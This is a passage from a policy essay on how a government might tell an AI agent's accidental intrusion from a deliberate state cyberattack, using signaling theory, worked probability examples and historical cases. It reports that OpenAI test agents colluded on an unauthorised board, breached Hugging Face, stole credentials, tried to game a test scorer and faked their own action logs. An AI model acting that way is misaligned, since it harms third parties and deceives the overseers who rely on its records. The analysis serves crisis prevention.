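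So it took a week after the intruder had gone to identify the source, even though both companies were American and willing to talk. On the day they made the connection, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported an AI-led attack by unknown attackers. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He doesn't argue the point, but the dates support him. For four days after the disclosure, American officials would have known about stolen keys, apparent decoys and a swarm of attacking machines. If a Chinese company's server name had then turned up in the records, few of them would have first suspected a failed test.

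### What the agents' own records showed

OpenAI let three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examine what the agents had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

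The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. They wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them, and they thought Hugging Face might hold clues. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. After OpenAI disclosed the test, Hugging Face wrote in the timeline that Schneier quotes that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. The investigators, who could read records from about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning, found that stealing answers mattered less to the agents than understanding the scorer.

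That difference would hardly matter to a government, because a test explains the break-in in both accounts. The difference does show what each side can learn. Hugging Face could see which files the intruder had opened, and the only customer content among them was five datasets apparently connected with that test and a similar one. But Hugging Face learned from OpenAI that the intruder was taking a test, and OpenAI held the records of the agents' written reasoning.

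About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The fakes they found were small trials. The agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

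A Chinese investigator who found faked entries in an American laboratory's logs would probably suspect a human cover-up, and in most cases that would be reasonable. The Hugging Face case shows that an agent can also falsify records for a reason unrelated to hiding from a government.

The investigators acknowledged that they had spent only six days at OpenAI, had relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, and might have missed subtler fakes. Their data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. They also had to infer the agents' motives from their written reasoning, although the same agents had faked other entries. But they saw little sign that the agents were interested in manipulating the reasoning itself.

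Some of the evidence looked like spying. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and gathered credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal services. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously, but professional spies behave that way too.

### Signs of malfunction and signs of attack

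None of the following signs is conclusive, and a state that wants to disguise an attack can imitate some of them.

| Sign | Why it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Favouring malfunction** | | |
| The traces lead to a commercial laboratory's accounts | Laboratories run their tests from their own accounts | Somebody may have stolen the account, or the laboratory may be working for its government |
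| Erratic targets | An agent goes wherever it thinks it will find help with its task | Criminals often attack whatever is badly protected, and a state can hit random targets to hide the one it wants |
| Goals tied to a test | A spy has little use for a test's answers or for a line of text hidden in an exercise | Many tests are public, so an attacker can copy their file names and search terms |
| **Favouring attack** | | |
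| Targets of military value | A rival would want them in a war | Laboratories build tests that imitate such targets, so an agent may look for the real ones |
| Timing with a crisis | A government has more reason to attack then | Laboratories test agents all year round, so some accidents will fall in a crisis |
| Patient concealment | An attacker wants to keep his access | An agent may hide what it did from an automated scorer |

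At the power company, the signs conflict. The network diagrams and the spare administrator account have obvious military value, but the intruder also searched for a specific line of text that exists nowhere on the company's computers. That search would be the best clue in the logs if the engineers noticed it, but they could easily miss it among thousands of commands or mistake the text for a secret code. A government could prepare to recognize such searches by keeping a list of public hacking tests, with the file names and hidden text that agents look for in each.

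An attacker can easily imitate an accident if he only has to leave a test's name in the logs. Ignoring valuable material is a greater sacrifice, so investigators should look at what the intruder left alone. An intruder who had access to all of a defence company's network for two days and opened only files about a hacking exercise would not be behaving like a typical spy. This clue can also mislead, because a state that only wanted to plant a hidden account for later use could leave everything else untouched without giving up anything it wanted.

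A state may also send AI agents deliberately, and they could make the same odd detours as a laboratory's test agents. Erratic behaviour is therefore evidence that an AI system acted, but weaker evidence that nobody ordered it to. This problem will grow if states use agents more, because odd detours will become common in real attacks.

### Combining the signs

Analysts can use a simple calculation to combine such signs. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that before looking at the details, Chinese analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion is a malfunction. For simplicity, they treat every other explanation as a deliberate attack.

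They first turn the 20 per cent chance of a malfunction into odds by dividing it by the 80 per cent chance of an attack, which gives 0.25. For each sign, they then estimate how many times as likely it would be after a malfunction as after an attack, and multiply the odds by that number. To turn the final odds back into a probability, they divide the odds by the odds plus one.

| Evidence | Likelihood under malfunction, compared with attack | Odds of malfunction | Chance of malfunction |
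|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Traces lead to a laboratory's account | 4 times | 1 | 50% |
| Erratic targets | 3 times | 3 | 75% |
| Erased logs | Half | 1.5 | 60% |

Suppose that of 10,000 intrusions, 2,000 are malfunctions and 8,000 are attacks. If 40 per cent of the malfunctions and 10 per cent of the attacks lead back to a laboratory's account, 800 of each remain. If 60 per cent of those malfunctions and 20 per cent of those attacks have erratic targets, 480 malfunctions and 160 attacks remain. If the intruder erased logs in 30 per cent of these malfunctions and 60 per cent of these attacks, 144 malfunctions and 96 attacks remain. Malfunctions therefore make up 144 of the 240 intrusions with all three features, or 60 per cent.

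The multiplication works only if the signs are independent of each other once the cause is fixed. In particular, attacks from a laboratory's account must be no more likely than other attacks to have erratic targets. This is doubtful, because an attacker who steals a laboratory's account to fake an accident would probably choose erratic targets too.

Suppose that half of the attacks from laboratory accounts have erratic targets, instead of a fifth. After the second sign there are still 480 malfunctions, but now 400 attacks. After the third there are 144 malfunctions and 240 attacks, so the chance of a malfunction is about 38 per cent. In the extreme case, erratic targets are just as common in attacks from laboratory accounts as in malfunctions, so the second sign adds nothing. The odds of a malfunction then rise from 0.25 to 1 after the first sign, stay at 1 after the second and fall to 0.5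 after the third, which makes the chance of a malfunction only 33 per cent. In both cases the analysts would now think an attack more likely than an accident, though the same evidence had led them to think the opposite.

The officer's initial estimate of the chance of a malfunction matters just as much. The three signs in the table together multiply the odds of a malfunction by six. An officer who starts at 5 per cent because he expects the worst of Washington ends at 24 per cent. A colleague who has read about the Hugging Face case and starts at 50 per cent ends at 86 per cent. Nobody can say which of them is right, because there are too few known malfunctions to work out how common they are among intrusions. This is one reason the strategic step remains a matter of judgement.

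The weight of the erased logs is also debatable. If malfunctioning agents erase logs as often as attackers do, this third sign should not change the odds, and the estimate stays at 75 per cent. The Hugging Face case supports that assumption a little, though the records the agents falsified there were OpenAI's records of their actions, not the victim's logs.

Such figures can make guesswork look precise if only the final percentage reaches the leaders. The calculation is more useful for finding where analysts disagree. If one analyst thinks that a laboratory's account makes malfunction four times as likely and another thinks it makes hardly any difference, they can argue about how often people steal such accounts. The calculation also makes them less likely to count the same clue twice.

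### What to look for next

Investigators learn most from evidence that would look different after a malfunction than after an attack. At the power company, the lights stayed on, and the intruder came back after the engineers had blocked it. These are two of the most striking facts in the case, but they fit both explanations and should not change the estimate much.

Investigators may learn more from other victims. In the Hugging Face case, the agents also used accounts and machines belonging to people unconnected with the company. If Chinese investigators found the same intruder at a power company, a university and a games studio, looking for the same line of text in all three, a test would become a much better explanation. But the investigators would need companies to report odd but harmless intrusions quickly, and few companies have much reason to do so.

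Speed also depends on having the right tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from a Chinese company, on their own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A government should choose and test such a model before an incident, particularly if its rival's companies make the best commercial ones.

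Even with good tools, Chinese investigators may only be able to estimate how likely it is that the agent malfunctioned, because the instructions the laboratory gave it are in California. Hugging Face and OpenAI found the source by comparing credentials. To do the same, Beijing would have to send Washington some of its own evidence, such as addresses, login times and account names, which would show a suspected attacker how much Chinese engineers had been able to see.

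## Whether to believe the other side's notice

Chinese officials who open the American notice at 01:30 on Tuesday have to consider that Washington may have ordered the intrusion and be lying. A government that had deliberately hacked the power company could send the same notice, naming a real laboratory, blaming a firewall setting and promising an update at 03:30. After the Medicare break-in, OpenAI's chief executive said that the agents "took actions we did not intend". Channel 4 News suggested that this explanation would not sound very convincing between Washington and Beijing.

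Every genuine accident makes a false claim of accident more plausible. Before 2026, a government that blamed its AI for a break-in abroad would have had little precedent to cite. Now it can point to the Hugging Face and Medicare cases and copy their details. It also doesn't need to show inspectors a broken machine, because nearly all the evidence that could prove an agent malfunctioned is in computer files the government itself holds.

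Beijing may retaliate over an accident if it disbelieves a true notice, or relax while American hackers are still in the grid if it believes a false one. It can safely follow some of the advice whether or not the notice is true, such as disabling the extra account and changing the factory password. Its engineers should be more suspicious of a notice with instructions to install a program or switch off an alarm, since an attacker might want them to do that.

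### Cheap and costly signals

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why some messages between rivals are more believable than others. As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, Jervis distinguished signals, which a government can send easily, from indices, which are too difficult, or too much a part of what the government is, to fake. The sentence "our AI malfunctioned" is a signal, because it is as easy to send when false as when true. An index would be something a government could hardly produce without a real accident, such as months of ordinary records from the same test.

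Jervis built on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and promises. Schelling thought that even an easily faked message could help after an accident. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he argued that the enemy might be less alarmed if told of the accident and asked to wait than if left to guess. The enemy would also learn from it how the sender interpreted the event. Without such a message from Washington, Beijing might fear that Washington had seen the Chinese engineers' countermeasures and was preparing for a fight.

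A message that is easy to send can also carry some information if lying is risky. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that threats between rivals can be informative even if making them takes no resources, because a threat may damage relations on other matters too. A false accident notice carries a similar risk. If Beijing discovered that an American notice was false, it would distrust later notices and probably American promises about trade or Taiwan as well. Some attackers would therefore prefer to send no notice.

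Governments can also deliberately make a message costly. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways to do this. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that would hurt them politically at home if they broke it. A president could promise on television to give Beijing the agent's logs within a month, for example. Leaders can also sink costs by giving up something at the outset that they can't get back, as when they mobilise troops. After an AI accident, the government could order the laboratory to halt all similar tests for a month.

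*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. The sender bears reducible costs now but can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, most kinds of signal became more credible only when the cost was high, but reducible costs helped even when they were low. If that result holds for governments, Washington could deposit money with a neutral bank and get it back once it had handed over the logs. But Quek tested threats and promises in controlled experiments, and no government has tried this after an AI accident.

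Beijing should look for steps that require little sacrifice after an accident but a large one during an attack. Shutting down the agent is such a step, because an honest sender wants it stopped anyway. The phrase "costly signal" can be misleading here, because if a step requires the same sacrifice from honest senders and attackers, an attacker who badly wants access to the grid may well make it.

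### Adding the notice to the estimate

In the earlier example, Chinese analysts put the chance of a malfunction at 60 per cent after looking at the traces. They can now add the notice to their calculation. The new numbers are also invented.

Suppose that out of 100 intrusions like this one, 60 are malfunctions and 40 are attacks. Suppose also that 80 per cent of governments whose agent had malfunctioned would send a notice, and that 60 per cent of attackers would send a false one as cover. Notices would then follow 48 of the malfunctions and 24 of the attacks, so a notice without supporting evidence would raise the chance of a malfunction only from 60 per cent to 67 per cent (48 out of 72).

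Now suppose 70 per cent of honest governments would send a notice and promptly stop the agent in a way the victim can observe, but only 10 per cent of attackers would, because the rest want to keep their access. That leaves 42 malfunctions and 4 attacks, so the chance of a malfunction rises to 91 per cent.

| What Beijing knows | Malfunctions | Attacks | Chance of malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the traces | 60 | 40 | 60% |
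| A notice has arrived, and nobody has checked for a shutdown | 48 | 24 | 67% |
| A notice has arrived and the agent has stopped | 42 | 4 | 91% |
| A notice has arrived but the agent has not stopped | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| No notice has arrived | 12 | 16 | 43% |

The fourth row follows from the same assumptions. Most honest senders would stop the agent, so a government that apologises while the intrusion continues looks worse than one that stays silent. This would be unfair to a government that can't stop the agent, perhaps because somebody has stolen the model or the agent has copied itself to machines abroad. Such a government should say in its first notice that it can't stop the agent, and do something else the victim can see, such as cutting off the rented machines one by one.

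The last row applies only if the sender has had time to find out about the accident. On the Saturday of the invented case, even an honest Washington would have been silent because nobody had read the logs yet, so Beijing should not have concluded anything from the silence.

A visible shutdown can do much to persuade even a suspicious officer that the agent malfunctioned. The officer who expected the worst of Washington put the chance of a malfunction at 24 per cent after seeing the traces. A notice alone would raise his estimate only to 30 per cent, but a notice with a shutdown would raise it to 69 per cent. Jervis's work suggests that there will be many such officers. According to Snyder, Jervis found that people tend to overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they cause.

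### When an attacker could afford to stop

Chinese engineers at the power company could partly check the shutdown. The laboratory stopped the agent at 00:10 on Tuesday, Beijing time, so the last connection in the company's logs should be from about that minute. But the engineers could not see whether the intruder had left another way in. The notice should therefore list every account and program the laboratory knows the agent created. If the engineers later found one missing from the notice, they would have reason to doubt the rest, though an honest sender that had read only half of the logs could also miss something.

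A saboteur who wants to black out the province during a war would lose the access he needs in the shutdown, but a spy who came for the network diagrams would lose very little because he already has them. The shutdown is therefore better evidence against sabotage than against spying. That is still useful to Beijing, which has more to fear from a blackout than from stolen diagrams.

An attacker also loses little by stopping if the defenders are about to throw him out, if he has a second hidden entrance, or if he only wanted to see how quickly they would react. If this were true of half the attackers instead of a tenth, the shutdown would follow 20 of the 40 attacks, and the chance of a malfunction would be only 68 per cent, about the same as after a notice alone.

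A notice is most convincing when the victim has not yet discovered the intrusion, because an undetected spy would usually keep quiet and stay in the network. OpenAI, for example, told Australia about a break-in that Australia's own agencies had missed.

### The embassy in Belgrade

The United States has tried before to persuade China that an attack was an accident. It blamed a faulty map for its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999. According to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest over Attack* (1999), China's representative read out a statement within hours that NATO had "flagrantly attacked" the embassy with three missiles from different angles, a description that hardly allowed for a stray bomb.

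The Americans apologised almost at once. On 8 May, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to the Chinese foreign minister to express her sorrow at the "accidental fall of bombs", according to *Albright Apologizes for Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (1999). President Clinton apologised again by telephone on 14 May, after Jiang Zemin had refused to take his call for a week, and promised a thorough investigation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The apologies did not restore relations quickly. A senior State Department official said in a broadcast on 20 May that Beijing had broken off cooperation in almost every area, according to USIA's transcript, *5/20 DAS Susan Shirk Worldnet on U.S.-China Relations* (1999).

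The United States did not give China a full explanation until mid-June, when Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering flew to Beijing. A CIA memo on the delegation, released in 2009, shows officials discussing how to make sure the Chinese would treat him well and whether to offer compensation. Nobody from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies had volunteered to go with him, although they had made the mistake and their experts could have answered the hardest questions.

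Pickering told his hosts about "three basic failures", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. The method the Americans used to locate their real target, a Yugoslav arms agency, was badly flawed. Their databases did not show the embassy's current location, and nobody who reviewed the target noticed either mistake. Time's *Trying to Build Bridges in China, but Burning Others* reported that the Chinese were "underwhelmed". Washington also handled the publicity poorly, briefing reporters only after China's state news agency had outlined the American explanation. The State Department published the text of Pickering's presentation (1999) on 6 July.

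John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary who had also dealt with Solar Sunrise, told Congress that nobody had thought the building was the Chinese embassy or had wanted to hit the embassy. *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999) reports that he also promised to change the targeting procedures. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but Beijing still did not accept that the bombing was a mistake.

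Chinese disbelief had some basis. The bombs had hit the building they were aimed at, and many Chinese found it hard to imagine that the world's best-equipped air force had relied on bad maps. In October 1999 two European newspapers, The Observer and Politiken, reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately, which American and British officials denied. But skilful execution is weak evidence of intent when the error came earlier. In the power company case, the agent broke in competently, but the mistake was an earlier firewall setting in California.

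### The missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan. According to a military statement quoted in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022), Pakistan's air defence centre detected the missile over India at 6.43 pm and saw it turn towards Pakistan. The missile damaged civilian property but killed nobody.

India could have warned Pakistan while the missile was in the air or straight afterwards, but it did not. Pakistan's military made the incident public on 10 March. India acknowledged it the next day in a four-sentence statement that blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Pakistan summoned India's envoy to protest (BusinessLIVE, *India says missile fired into Pakistan was an accident*, 2022), but it did not fire back. *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* (Gluck, 2022) notes that Pakistan did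 not appear to threaten retaliation publicly either.

India then changed its explanation to human error. Its air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedure. The News International's *BrahMos missile Pakistan again asks India for joint probe* reports that experts in India had also doubted the original story. Pakistan's government replied that India could not hide failures in its handling of strategic weapons "beneath the veneer of individual human error", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. Pakistan also asked for a joint investigation. A year later, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that India had neither agreed to one nor shared the findings of its own inquiry (*Pakistan reiterates its concern on India's irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile*,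 2023).

### Why the two cases ended differently

The United States apologised within a day, explained the error in detail, paid compensation and punished its staff. India said little, changed its account and refused a joint investigation. Yet Pakistan did not react more harshly than China did, which suggests that the quality of the explanation did not decide the outcome.

The events themselves probably mattered more. The bombs in Belgrade killed people in the Chinese embassy, during a war that Beijing opposed. The Indian missile killed nobody, and Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, stresses that it was unarmed and hit no military target. A single missile without a warhead makes little sense as an attack, so Pakistan had evidence on its own soil and didn't have to rely on India's word. BusinessLIVE adds that tensions between the two countries had eased in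 the months before.

Two cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered. They also don't show that a good explanation is useless, since Chinese anger might have lasted longer without Pickering's visit. Pakistan held back without ever accepting India's account, and China did not answer the bombing with force, so a government can decide against retaliation before it has decided what to believe.

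The power company case resembles the Pakistan case in that nobody died and the lights stayed on, but it resembles Belgrade in that the target was valuable and the two governments distrust each other. Beijing and Washington were already interpreting ambiguous technology with suspicion in 2026. According to a Chinese-language commentary from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, China's national vulnerability database classified a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as an implanted "backdoor", and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The classification implied that the flaw was deliberate.

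### What Washington could offer as proof

Washington has several ways to support its notice, but a determined government could fake each of them to some extent.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it reveals | How an attacker could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | The sender is not trying to keep its access secret | That the laboratory lost control, and roughly how fast it noticed | Write the notice before the attack and send it on discovery |
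| Shutdown | The sender controls the agent and is giving up access | Little, apart from who was in control | Stop after stealing the files, or keep a hidden entrance |
| Sealed, time-stamped logs | Nobody has changed the records since a given time | Nothing until the sender opens them, then how the agent works | Record a false exercise from the start |
| Joint or third-party review | Outsiders have found the explanation consistent with the records | Parts of the model, the tests and both sides' defences | Show the reviewers only selected machines |
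| Punishment | The government treats the event as wrongdoing | Names, and possibly internal procedures | Sacrifice a junior employee |
| Compensation | The government accepts some of the cost | The sum, and sometimes an estimate of the damage | Pay, if the operation was worth more |

A laboratory can seal its logs by having its computers turn each hour's log into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the log changes. If the computers also feed each hash into the next one, nobody can alter an entry from Friday evening without changing every later hash. The laboratory sends each hash to an outside timekeeper as soon as it is made and keeps the logs itself. In a dispute, it opens the logs to Beijing, which recalculates the hashes and checks that they match the timekeeper's.

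Sealed logs are useful evidence only if the laboratory seals them continuously. If it sealed Friday's log on Monday, the log wouldn't prove what happened on Friday, because someone could have forged it over the weekend. Sealing also doesn't guarantee that the entries are true. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records in the Hugging Face case, and a patient government could record an entire fake exercise before it attacked.

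Chinese investigators could make such a forgery harder by asking for more than the log of the intrusion. In the invented case, the laboratory should have sealed records of the practice network from weeks earlier, including other runs in which agents looked for the same line of text but never escaped the network. A forger would have to prepare all of these in advance, with plausible dates and failures. Matching the American log against the power company's own would help less, because a deliberate attacker would also know what happened during the intrusion and could provide a log that matched.

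Outside reviewers can check more than a log, if the host lets them. OpenAI gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research six days with its agents' records. Beijing would probably not regard two American organisations as neutral, so it would want its own experts, or experts from a country both sides trusted, to take part. In *Arms Control*, Schelling proposed something similar for nuclear crises: a force of observers who would watch the enemy at the enemy's invitation and report home at once through channels their own government could trust. The host would choose what the observers saw but could not change their reports.

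Washington would worry about what Chinese experts might learn from an unreleased model. The two governments could limit a visit to one weekend's logs, read on computers without a network connection, and exclude the model's inner workings. Even then, the reviewers could report only that they had found no sign in the records they saw that an American agency had secretly asked for the intrusion, which would not prove that none had. Both governments would also have to agree on the procedure before an accident. India's refusal shows that they would have little chance of agreeing on one afterwards.

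Punishment and compensation are weaker evidence that an incident was an accident, because they come late and a deliberate attacker could easily bear them. The $32.5 million that Washington agreed to pay for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was tiny compared with the cost of the air war. Punishment can also discourage employees from reporting the next mistake. Both may still be right, since victims deserve compensation and a reckless laboratory should face consequences.

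A country's leader and its intelligence analysts may also look for different proof that a notice is true. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries' intentions, argues that political leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different signals because of their own biases and organisational interests. A call from the American president might persuade Xi but not his analysts, who might find sealed logs more convincing, though Xi would not read them himself. Washington should provide both if it can.

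If officials can do only a few things on the first day, they should send the notice early, stop the agent where the victim can see it, and hand over the hashes. An honest government can do all three quickly and lose little by it. A review can follow within weeks.

### What the sender admits in law

American lawyers may object that a notice would make the United States legally responsible for the intrusion. The usual guide to state responsibility is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat much of the text as existing law, although it is not a treaty. Under the articles, a state is generally not responsible for what private people and companies do unless they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or it later adopts their conduct as its own.

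Washington could report that a private laboratory's agent entered the power company without admitting that the United States had carried out the intrusion. Even a government contract with the laboratory would probably not make the intrusion an act of the United States. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that American money and training for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make Washington responsible for all their abuses, because the evidence did not show that Washington had effective control of the operations concerned. But an official who defended the intrusion as useful research could bring the United States closer to adopting it as its own act.

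The answer changes if a government agency ran the agent. A state is responsible for its own agencies even when they exceed their instructions. If an intelligence agency's AI agent strayed into the power grid, the state would be responsible even if it hadn't intended this. This gives a government another reason to describe a state agent as a private one.

Washington may also have a duty to prevent harm from its territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

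Governments disagree about whether this binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of experts listed a similar principle in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) treats it as binding when an operation has serious adverse consequences for another state. France and the Netherlands also treat it as law, but the United States and Britain have not accepted it as binding for cyber operations. Even under the manual's rule, Chinese lawyers would have to argue that copied diagrams and a spare account were serious enough when nobody had lost power.

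The duty depends mainly on what the government knew. Washington knew nothing about the agent before Monday morning, although Beijing could argue that it should have known. A notice records when American officials found out, and after that they would find it hard to excuse doing nothing. Delaying the notice to avoid creating that record would do little to help, because the laboratory's call to Washington would already be on record. It could also hurt the American case, since Albania lost its own partly because it gave no warning.

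A government can also pay without admitting that it had to. The United States described its payment to the victims of the Belgrade bombing as voluntary and not based on any legal obligation.

### Whether people excuse a machine

The available experiments give a government little reason to hope that blaming an AI system will leave the foreign public less angry than if a person had made the mistake. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues showed Americans scenarios in which either a person or a machine caused harm. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the outcome, and they excused people more readily than machines for accidents.

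People also look for a human to blame. In experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues, published in 2020, participants read about crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. They blamed the driver more than the car.

Neither study involved a foreign government. Participants could also take the story as true, whereas Chinese readers would first ask whether the agent had really acted alone. But the results suggest that Washington would gain little public sympathy by talking about the AI as if nobody were in charge of it. It would probably do better to say who made the mistake and what they did to stop the agent.

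## Holding back retaliation and stopping the agent

Beijing has to choose a response before it can be sure whether to believe the American notice. It can strike back by sending Chinese hackers into an American power company, wait for better evidence, or work with Washington to stop the agent. It can do the last two at once, with Chinese engineers helping to stop the agent while their leaders wait.

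### When retaliation is worth the risk

Beijing could make the mistake of retaliating against an accident, or of leaving a real attack unanswered. The loss from the first mistake, L, includes Washington's response to what it would see as an unprovoked intrusion. The loss from the second, R, includes the attackers' continued access to the grid and the encouragement they would take from getting away with it.

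Let p be the chance that the intrusion was an attack. Retaliation is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is p × R. Retaliation has the smaller expected loss only if

p > L / (L + R).

Suppose L is 6 and R is 14, in arbitrary units. These numbers are invented, like the probabilities in the earlier example. The limit is then 6 divided by 20, or 30 per cent.

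| What Beijing knows | Chance of an attack | Expected loss from retaliating | Expected loss from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the traces | 40% | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| A notice has arrived | 33% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| A notice has arrived and the agent has stopped | 9% | 5.5 | 1.2 |

Under this rule, Beijing would retaliate on the traces alone, and would still retaliate if it received a notice without a shutdown. Only the visible shutdown lowers the chance of an attack below the limit.

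These results are fragile. The officer who expected the worst of Washington would still put the chance of an attack at 31 per cent after a notice and a shutdown, just above the limit. The rule also assumes that justified retaliation does no harm to the side that retaliates. If it did 2 points of harm, because the attacker might hit back again, the limit would rise to 33 per cent, exactly Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack after a notice alone. With margins this narrow, leaders shouldn't base their decision on the arithmetic alone. It is more useful for making their advisers state how bad they think each mistake would be. In the 2024 survey, for instance, the Americans who wanted to be about 60 per cent certain of the attacker answered as if wrongful retaliation were one and a half times as bad as an unanswered attack.

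The limit also depends on the response. If a military strike after an accident did 60 points of harm and R stayed at 14, Beijing would need to be 81 per cent sure of an attack. Disconnecting the power company's control network from the outside world might do half a point of harm if the intrusion turned out to be harmless, so a 3 per cent chance of an attack would justify it. Beijing can take that step on Saturday afternoon without deciding who is to blame.

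### What waiting costs

A government that finds an intruder in its grid can usually retaliate next week instead of today. If Beijing decides on Saturday to wait until Wednesday, Washington has time to discover the accident, and Chinese engineers have time to check whether the agent has stopped.

Of 100 intrusions like this one, 60 are malfunctions and 40 are attacks. On the earlier assumptions, a notice and a shutdown follow 42 of the malfunctions and 4 of the attacks, so Beijing holds back. In the other 18 malfunctions and 36 attacks, either no notice arrives or the agent keeps running, so Beijing retaliates. Beijing loses 14 points for each of the 4 attacks it leaves unanswered and 6 points for each of the 18 malfunctions it retaliates against, for a total of 164 points. Answering the other 36 attacks several days late adds to the loss.

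| Policy in all 100 cases | Total loss if delay costs 1 point per attack | Total loss if delay costs 6 points per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate at once | 360 | 360 |
| Never retaliate | 560 | 560 |
| Wait until Wednesday, then decide | 200 | 380 |

Waiting is the best policy unless the delay loses more than about 5.4 points per attack. The loss depends mostly on whether the damage is still spreading. At the power company, the engineers can cut off the control network and wait with little further harm. If the intruder were disabling one hospital after another, a four-day delay could be disastrous.

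Even then, damage is a reason not to wait only if retaliation would have prevented it. Retaliation can't deter a runaway agent, because nobody is directing it, and could distract the people in California who can switch the agent off. If a hostile government is behind the attack, retaliation might make it stop or provoke it into a bigger attack. When damage is spreading, Beijing should therefore put containment first, and retaliate early only if it has good reason to think the attacker would stop.

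The wait also has to be long enough for evidence to arrive. The notice arrived 57 and a half hours after officials in Beijing had their report, so if they had waited only a day, the chance of an attack would still have been 40 per cent. They could shorten the wait by asking Washington about the intruder on Saturday.

Players in RAND's exercise worried that other states would exploit the crisis and wanted ways to deter them while the United States dealt with the cyberattack, according to Smith and colleagues. Beijing might have the same worry and put some of its forces on alert while it waits. If so, it should tell Washington why, as the Americans told Moscow in 2001, because an unexplained alert could start a second misunderstanding.

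### How automation shortens the time

A program that retaliated whenever the chance of an attack passed 30 per cent would have struck on Saturday, more than two days before the notice. That would have been too early, even though the program had followed its rule correctly.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that if machines fight faster than people can respond, a small accident could turn into a catastrophe before anybody has time to intervene. Chinese scholars have called the point where combat outpaces human response a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". A government might reluctantly hand control to machines because it fears being slower than its rival.

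Horowitz and Scharre also doubted that a machine could follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Today's models could explain that order well, but nobody has shown that they would act on it sensibly in a real crisis. Much automated defence is far simpler and follows fixed rules. CNAS noted in 2022 that nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, whereas some shipboard defence systems did not.

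Letting junior officers strike back causes a similar problem. An officer defending one network may see the intruder's commands but not the American notice, which may have gone to another ministry. He may also rely on software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machines' recommendations. Liao added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

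Consulting several intelligence agencies may be a weaker check than leaders expect. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay's warning that the agencies will probably use the same AI models, trained on overlapping data. Three reports blaming Washington could then repeat the same mistake but look like independent confirmation.

Governments can avoid this without giving up automation. Software can safely block an address, disconnect a machine, save the logs and alert someone, since these steps stay inside the victim's own network and engineers can reverse them. Entering a foreign network should require approval from a named senior official who has first checked whether a notice has arrived.

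### The 2024 and 2026 statements on human control

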